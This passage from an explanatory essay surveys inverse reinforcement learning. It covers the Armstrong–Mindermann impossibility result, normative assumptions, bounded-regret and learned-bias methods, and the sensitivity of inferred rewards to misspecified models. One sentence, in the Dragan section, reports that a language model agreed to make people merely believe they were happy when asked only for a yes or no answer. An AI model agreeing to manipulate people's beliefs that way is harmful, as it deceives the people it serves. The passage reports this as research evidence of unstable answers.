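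- $(p_g, R_\pi)$. The reward $R_\pi$ is 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, and the greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. The reward is −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

An AI that adopted the zero reward would have no reason to do anything. With $R_\pi$ it would copy the person, mistakes included, and with $-R_\pi$ it would do anything except what the person would have done.

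All three absurd pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Given any compatible pair $(p, R)$, including the simplest, a short piece of extra code can apply $p$ to $R$ to obtain $\pi$, then build any of the absurd pairs from $\pi$. If this code takes up $c$ bits, no absurd pair is more than $c$ bits longer than the simplest compatible pair. Describing a whole person's behaviour might take billions of bits, while the extra code performs only a few basic operations and its length doesn't depend on the person.

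Reversing someone's values also adds little complexity to the explanation. The planner $-p$ flips the sign of a reward function before using it, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the pair $(-p, -R)$ fits the behaviour whenever $(p, R)$ does, with only two extra minus signs. A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so even a ten-bit difference would change the probability by a factor of about 1,000. But which pair takes more bits may depend on an arbitrary feature of the programming language, such as whether finding the largest item takes more code than finding the smallest.

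The proofs require a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which $c$ is small. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. No agreed definition excludes such languages, but ordinary languages can express these operations in a few lines.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered some possible fixes. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out $(p_\pi, 0)$, which takes barely longer to run than $\pi$. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails too, because the zero reward and the greedy planner are both about as simple as possible. Requiring both parts to be similarly complex would exclude all three pairs, but someone could satisfy this rule by using one absurd pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

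### Whether the sensible explanation is more complex

These proofs show that absurd explanations are close to the simplest available. They do not settle whether the sensible explanation, the one that matches human judgement about what counts as a mistake, is equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is more complex and give three arguments for this.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to get the size of every such effect right. They also argue that judgements of rationality contain information that isn't in the behaviour. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and people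 sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Finally, thinkers have spent thousands of years looking for a simple way to derive values from behaviour without finding one.

The sensible pair could still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If people act by pursuing wants with an imperfect planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain those wants and that planner. The absurd pairs would then contain the sensible one and be slightly longer. The sensible pair's complexity doesn't count against it, because any program that reproduces a whole person will be complex. The conjecture's supporters also have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't rule out using simplicity in physics. A single law that lists every event could describe the history of the universe, yet physicists successfully rely on simplicity to find better laws.

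The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because theories in physics are judged largely by their predictions. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong separates two reasons for attributing goals to someone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" attributes goals to predict what the person will do, whereas a helpful AI has to attribute them in order to satisfy them. Choosing the simplest explanation may well produce an excellent predictor of the donut buyer without indicating which evenings were mistakes. A sensible pair must also contain the size of the mistake in every situation, whereas $(p_\pi, 0)$ and $(p_g, R_\pi)$ have no mistakes to record. The sensible pair therefore has to be longer, unless some short program can work out the mistakes from the behaviour alone.

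Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence for the conjecture but far from a proof. The reversed pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true, because it is always about as short as the sensible pair. But the conjecture does affect how much an observer has to assume. If the sensible pair is the simplest, it might be enough to assume that people generally pursue what they want rather than avoid it. If the conjecture is true, ruling out the absurd pairs would leave many others that are nearly as bad.

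A reader of Armstrong's essay on the subject suggested testing reward functions against ordinary behaviour. For example, if someone picks up a knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, a reward function that favours the stabbing could be ruled out. Armstrong replied that excluding a particular reward function is easy, but that there are so many simple wrong ones that the exclusions would amount to specifying the right one by hand.

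### Looking inside the brain

The theorem concerns policies, and two minds can have the same policy but compute it differently. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a very strong hand. Her opponent can beat it only if he holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but he has been betting as if he does. She calls his bet. She might be calling because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The call fits both motives, even though their reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

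Her decision procedure could show whether she wants to win or lose. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The theorem does not apply to this kind of evidence, because it goes beyond the policy. But the evidence helps only if the observer knows which part of the procedure represents "my chance of winning". In code, a programmer's labels might identify that part, but neurons have no labels.

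Even a full and readable algorithm may not be enough to separate an agent's values from its mistakes. Armstrong's essay describes a machine whose whole algorithm is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to keep pressing another. The machine may value the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes. It may always have valued the second, in which case the switch sets it free. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. For a person, these would correspond to coercion, liberation and a change of taste. Brain data could make some of these readings much more natural than others, but an observer would still need a rule for which processes count as values.

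### The assumptions people share

People infer what others want every day, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which people can't have learned from observation alone. For example, most people would never consider that a friend who eats donuts might hate donuts and be choosing badly on purpose.

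An AI could start with some of the same assumptions. Shah suggests assuming that regret usually signals a mistake, or that what people say about their values mostly agrees with what they do. If the donut buyer often says "I wish I'd gone to the café", either assumption makes temptation a better explanation than a love of donuts. Without such an assumption, the complaint is just more behaviour, and a planner that makes people misreport their wishes would explain it equally well.

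Language models may have picked up many of these assumptions from human writing. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recalls worrying that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a carefully built house of cards. By 2024, a language model could infer that the owner probably cared about it. Her concern had become that developers still train systems on a reward learned from human feedback, which human mistakes can distort, rather than on what a language model can infer about people's wishes. Asking the model directly is promising, but she found the answers unstable. When asked to explain its answer, one model refused to make people merely believe they were happy, but it agreed when asked only for yes or no.

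### What a limit on people's errors can buy

A normative assumption can also be a numerical limit on a demonstrator's regret. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that several imperfect demonstrators share one true reward function and that each has a declared maximum regret. Their method keeps every reward function under which each demonstrator's regret stays within that maximum, and it needs no other model of their mistakes.

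To fix the scale, rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the café is worth 0.67 and donuts 0.33. The donut buyer then has a regret of about 0.27 an evening. If the declared limit on regret is 0.27, the café could be worth anything from 0 to 0.67, so either place could be better. A friend with the same values goes to the café on 95% of evenings and has a limit of 0.02. Under both limits, the café must be worth between 0.49 and 0.67, so nearly all the remaining reward functions favour it.

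But if someone swaps the two limits, the same behaviour implies that the café's reward is between 0.45 and 0.51. Most of the remaining reward functions then give donuts a higher reward than the café, and the true one has been ruled out. Kim and colleagues therefore assume in their guarantees that the declared limits don't exclude the true reward.

Given that assumption, they proved two bounds on the gap, which is the largest regret that the truly best policy has under any remaining reward function. One applies when some average of the demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour. Let $d$ list how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, and let $d^*$ be this list for the best policy. Then

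$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \min\big\{\lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \epsilon\big\},$$

where the minimum is over all weighted averages of the demonstrators' lists $d$ and their limits $\epsilon$.

The other bound doesn't require anyone to be close to the best policy. For any reward function $r$, the regret of demonstrator $k$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(d_k, r) = \mathrm{Reg}(d^*, r) + r^\top(d^* - d_k).$$

Suppose that the best policy has a regret above δ under a wrong reward function $r$. If its lead over demonstrator $k$ under $r$ is at least $\epsilon_k - \delta$, the demonstrator's regret exceeds their limit $\epsilon_k$, and the method discards $r$. Kim and colleagues proved that this happens if demonstrator $k$'s regret is within δ of their limit under some correct reward function, and the best policy's lead over them is larger under $r$ than under that function. If, for each such $r$, at least one demonstrator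 rules it out in this way, the gap is at most δ. The limits therefore have to be fairly tight as well as true, because a very generous limit excludes almost no reward functions.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The policy that was optimal for the reward function their method chose had an average regret of 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all 20. With a maximum-entropy method, average regret fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their detours. Kim and colleagues' method also did better in a test with a small language model and five simulated demonstrators, who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The reward it learned ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the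 time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

A reward that is the same for every action satisfies any limit, just as the all-zero reward satisfied Ng and Russell's condition. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, from the reward functions that satisfy the limit, the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. This is a further normative assumption, though a mild one.

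Real demonstrators don't state their maximum regret. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the result performs. Anyone can do that check for arithmetic, but for the donut buyer it would require knowing whether they really prefer the café.

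## Learning the biases from data, and the cost of a slightly wrong model

Kim and colleagues' method needs no model of people's mistakes, but someone has to specify how large the mistakes are. An algorithm could instead learn how people plan, including the mistakes they make, from examples of their behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated demonstrators.

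The motivating example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway, which is a case of the planning fallacy. An algorithm that allows only for random error can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. If the algorithm attributes the student's late nights to hyperbolic discounting, it may infer that the student enjoys them, and an assistant might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

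### One planner for many tasks

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning a planner and a reward from behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They mainly assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, so a single planner has to explain many different choices. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. It also doesn't exclude the reversed pair $(-p, -R)$. To exclude that pair, they tried telling the algorithm the demonstrator's rewards in some of the tasks or, alternatively, assuming that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

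Value iteration, a standard way to plan on a grid, gives each square a value equal to its reward plus the discounted value of the best square within reach, and repeats the calculation until the values settle. Shah and colleagues replaced it with a *value iteration network*, a neural network that performs similar repeated steps but has adjustable numbers in place of the fixed rules. It can therefore learn to plan badly, for example by overlooking distant rewards. An algorithm can calculate how small changes to the network's numbers or its input rewards would change the behaviour it predicts. The algorithm can then adjust either the network or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the predictions match the demonstrator's actions.

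The method with known rewards trains the network on the tasks whose rewards are known, then freezes it and searches for the rewards in the remaining tasks. Reddy and colleagues used the same two stages to correct for users' false beliefs about dynamics. The method without known rewards first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses it to make a first guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrator, so it assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal only in choosing the starting point.

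### What the gridworld tests found

The demonstrators moved around randomly generated 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Six of them were an optimal planner, a Naive and a Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one that was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one that was underconfident. The other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise added. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the method with known rewards also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally with the reward it had inferred and measuring the true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

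The last column below shows their overall averages. The other two columns average their scores separately over the six noiseless and the six noisy demonstrators.

| Method | Noiseless | Noisy | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann noise | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Neural planner, learned with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
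| Neural planner, learned without known rewards | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average. But without noise, learning a demonstrator's biases was hardly better than assuming none. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and an assistant can do nearly as well as possible by going there and staying. The task is therefore a rather weak test of whether a method has learned the biases. The clearest gain was for noisy hyperbolic discounters. With known rewards, the learned planner scored about 98.5% for the Naive discounter and 98.8% for the Sophisticated one, while assuming Boltzmann noise gave 77.3% and 74.5%.

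The starting point mattered far more than the choice between the two learning methods. When Shah and colleagues adjusted the network and the rewards together without first training the network to imitate an optimal agent, the average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. But this version predicted behaviour better. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from optimal planning.

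This is the impossibility result in practice. Training improves only the predictions, so the network can learn to use the numbers in the reward map in an unusual way, in which a low number might mark a square that the demonstrator likes. The network and reward map then predict behaviour well together, but the reward is useless to any planner that treats higher numbers as better. The published table gives exactly the same score, 2.6 ± 3.7, for all twelve demonstrators, which looks like a mistake, but a variant that adjusted the network and the rewards in turn supports the same conclusion. On the optimal demonstrator, removing the variant's optimal starting point barely changed the share of actions it predicted, from 62.8% to 63.0%, but cut its reward score from 86.2% to −4.2%.

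### Whether learning the biases was worth it

Shah and colleagues concluded that the drop in performance from replacing an exact planner with a neural network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases. Their main evidence comes from the optimal demonstrator, on which an exact planner that assumed optimality scored 98.1% and the neural planner learned with known rewards scored 86.9%. The exact planner also did well on the noiseless biased demonstrators, scoring from 87.5% to 98.9%.

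But the exact planner scored only 8.7% on the Boltzmann demonstrator, whose choices are noisy, presumably because it had to treat random slips as deliberate. Its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9%, well below both learning methods. So their conclusion holds only where the exact planner's assumption about noise is right. A fairer comparison would use an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann noise, as most IRL algorithms do, but their results don't include one.

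Later work suggests that the neural planner was the weak point. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) also starts from examples of behaviour with known rewards, but trains a network to predict the reward directly from the behaviour, without a planner. On Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, this method came close to the maximum score for every type of demonstrator and always matched or beat the learned planner with known rewards.

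Schwarzer and colleagues also tried it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only gestured towards the goal, without picking anything up. On a scale where 0 means no progress towards the goal and 1 means reaching it, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods scored 0 or less. But this took a lot of labelled data: 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In a test with another kind of misleading demonstration, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each reduced the score from 0.78 to 0.02.

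They proved that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method learns the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. Suppose some people in the training data choose donuts on 80% of evenings, and three-quarters of them really prefer the café by 1, while the rest prefer donuts by 1. The method would learn that such people prefer the café by 0.5 on average, and an assistant would recommend the café to all of them.

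That is the best anyone could do from the behaviour alone. But it requires someone to already know what the people in the training data wanted, and new people to resemble them. In a simulator, the programmer knows the rewards because they wrote them. For real donut buyers, the labels would have to come from what people say or from someone's judgement, and either source would bring in the normative assumptions.

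### How much error the standard models tolerate

Any learned or hand-built model of a person will be at least slightly wrong. Christiano, and later Steinhardt and Evans in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), warned that a model can predict behaviour well and still get preferences wrong. Steinhardt and Evans also pointed out that parts other than the model of biases can be wrong. For example, an algorithm that has only a short record of each person's behaviour may misinterpret actions that serve a long-term plan.

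Skalse and Abate turned the worry into theorems in their 2023 paper. Suppose that an algorithm assumes the behavioural model $f$, but the person with the true reward $R^*$ really follows $g$. With unlimited data, the algorithm finds a reward $R_h$ that satisfies

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The model is robust to the mismatch if $R_h$ is good enough whatever $R^*$ is. "Good enough" here can mean either that $R_h$ has the same optimal policies as $R^*$ or that it ranks all policies in the same order.

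The optimality model assumes that a person always takes the best action. If the person ever does otherwise, the inferred reward makes the wrong actions optimal.

The Boltzmann model does much better. It recovers the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever the exact pattern of errors. The donut buyer fails this condition because they choose the worse option on most evenings, but someone who gave in to temptation on only 30% of evenings would satisfy it.

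Getting the full ranking right is harder, and the Boltzmann model guarantees it only if nothing except β is wrong. Suppose the walker values a new noodle shop at 0 and chooses the café on 50% of evenings, noodles on 30% because the shop is on their way, and donuts on 20%. The Boltzmann model correctly ranks the café first but wrongly ranks noodles above donuts, so an assistant using it would suggest noodles when the café is closed.

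### A tiny error in the discount factor

All these guarantees require the algorithm to know the discount factor and the transition dynamics exactly. In 2023, Skalse and Abate supposed that a small error in either would do little harm, and left the question for later work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that the harm from a small error isn't guaranteed to be small.

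Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They first removed differences that never affect how policies rank, such as potential shaping, then scaled both rewards to the same size and took half the straight-line distance between them. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5 the rewards are essentially unrelated, as are most pairs of rewards chosen at random. They proved that for all the standard models, any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or practically 0.5 from the true one.

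One of their examples has three states, which we can call work, a park and home. The walker can go from work straight home or through the park. Suppose we add $\gamma x$ to the reward for entering the park and subtract $x$ from the reward for the walk home from there. The second change comes one step later, so someone with discount factor $\gamma$ values the two together at $\gamma x - \gamma x = 0$ and behaves as before. Someone with a different factor $\gamma'$ values them at $(\gamma - \gamma')x$, which we can make as large as we like by choosing $x$.

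Suppose two walkers both have a discount factor of 0.9 and get a reward of 1 for going straight home. The first gets nothing from the park route. The second gets a reward of −900 for entering the park and 1,000 for walking home from it (so $x$ is −1,000). The park route's value to the second walker is −900 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, the same as for the first, so the two behave identically.

An algorithm that assumes a factor of 0.91 would value the second walker's park route at −900 + 910 = 10. With that factor, the second walker should go through the park and the first should go straight home. But both walkers behave the same way, so the algorithm has to infer the same reward for both and will be wrong about one of them. The same thing happens with an assumed factor of 0.9001 if the two park rewards are a hundred times larger.

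Judging the result by the walkers' true discount factor of 0.9 doesn't solve the problem. The algorithm might infer a reward of 910 for entering the park and −1,000 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.91, these cancel out, but with 0.9 they add up to 10, so a machine that planned with the true factor would send both walkers through the park.

Errors in the dynamics cause problems in a similar way. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, with rewards of 1,000 and −1,000. The average reward is 0, but if the algorithm uses probabilities of 51% and 49%, it calculates an average of 20. This matters for methods like Reddy and colleagues', because an estimate of someone's beliefs is never exact.

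### Using a reward in a new environment

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even when the standard behavioural models describe a person perfectly, they can't guarantee that the learned reward will work in another environment. For example, an algorithm that correctly assumes a factor of 0.9 still can't tell the two walkers apart. That does no harm while everyone plans with 0.9, but a machine that plans with 0.91, using either reward, may choose the wrong route. This weakens Ng and Russell's reason for valuing reward functions, which was that a machine can take them from one environment to another.

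The gym membership problem has the same cause, since the adviser discounts differently from the person. Skalse and Abate proved that the kind of ambiguity found with hyperbolic discounting also arises, in some environments, with people who give full weight to the next few steps and none to anything later.

A more accurate model of people's errors wouldn't necessarily remove the sensitivity to dynamics. Skalse and Abate proved that this sensitivity affects every behavioural model that derives a person's actions from $Q^*$, the value of each action to an optimal planner, whatever pattern of mistakes the model adds.

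### How much weight the worst case deserves

These theorems are about guarantees, and a single bad reward function is enough to break a guarantee. The bad reward in the park example is also strange, since it has someone lose 900 and then gain 1,000 on a walk home where the choice of route is worth 1. If all rewards had to be between -10 and 10, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.91 would change the value of the park route by at most 0.1, which is too little to reverse a preference of 1.

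It could still reverse a preference of 0.05, which would be a serious error under Skalse and Abate's distance because that distance ignores the overall size of rewards. This is also the reason for another of their theorems, that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward can guarantee a good result after an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour. Someone with β = 1 who values the café 0.004 more than donuts chooses it on 50.1% of evenings, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it on 49.9%. Their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1, but either person would lose only 0.004 in reward an evening if the two were confused.

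Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results. In an extreme case from the 2023 paper, where only one transition carries any reward, an error in the discount factor does no harm because the factor doesn't affect which policies are best. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and an observer can't confirm that from behaviour. Plans like the gym membership, where a large negative reward is followed by a large positive one, are also too common to rule out.

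Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of the person can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. They also proved that, under further assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They tested their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

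Skalse and Abate object to those further assumptions. One is that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL. Another is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the fit worsens steadily and quickly in every direction away from the best reward. Hong and colleagues leave open whether this usually holds. They also measure error by the plain distance between two lists of rewards, so doubling every reward can count as a large error although it changes no decision, while reversing the order of two nearly equal rewards counts as a small one.

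Experiments give some reason to think approximate models are still useful. In the study that found some biases more informative than rationality, Chan and colleagues also gave their algorithm the right type of bias with the wrong strength. In many cases it still inferred rewards much better than an algorithm that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even a model with the wrong kind of short-sightedness did significantly better than a model with no short-sightedness. But their small environments may have contained few of the large, offsetting rewards that make the worst cases bad.
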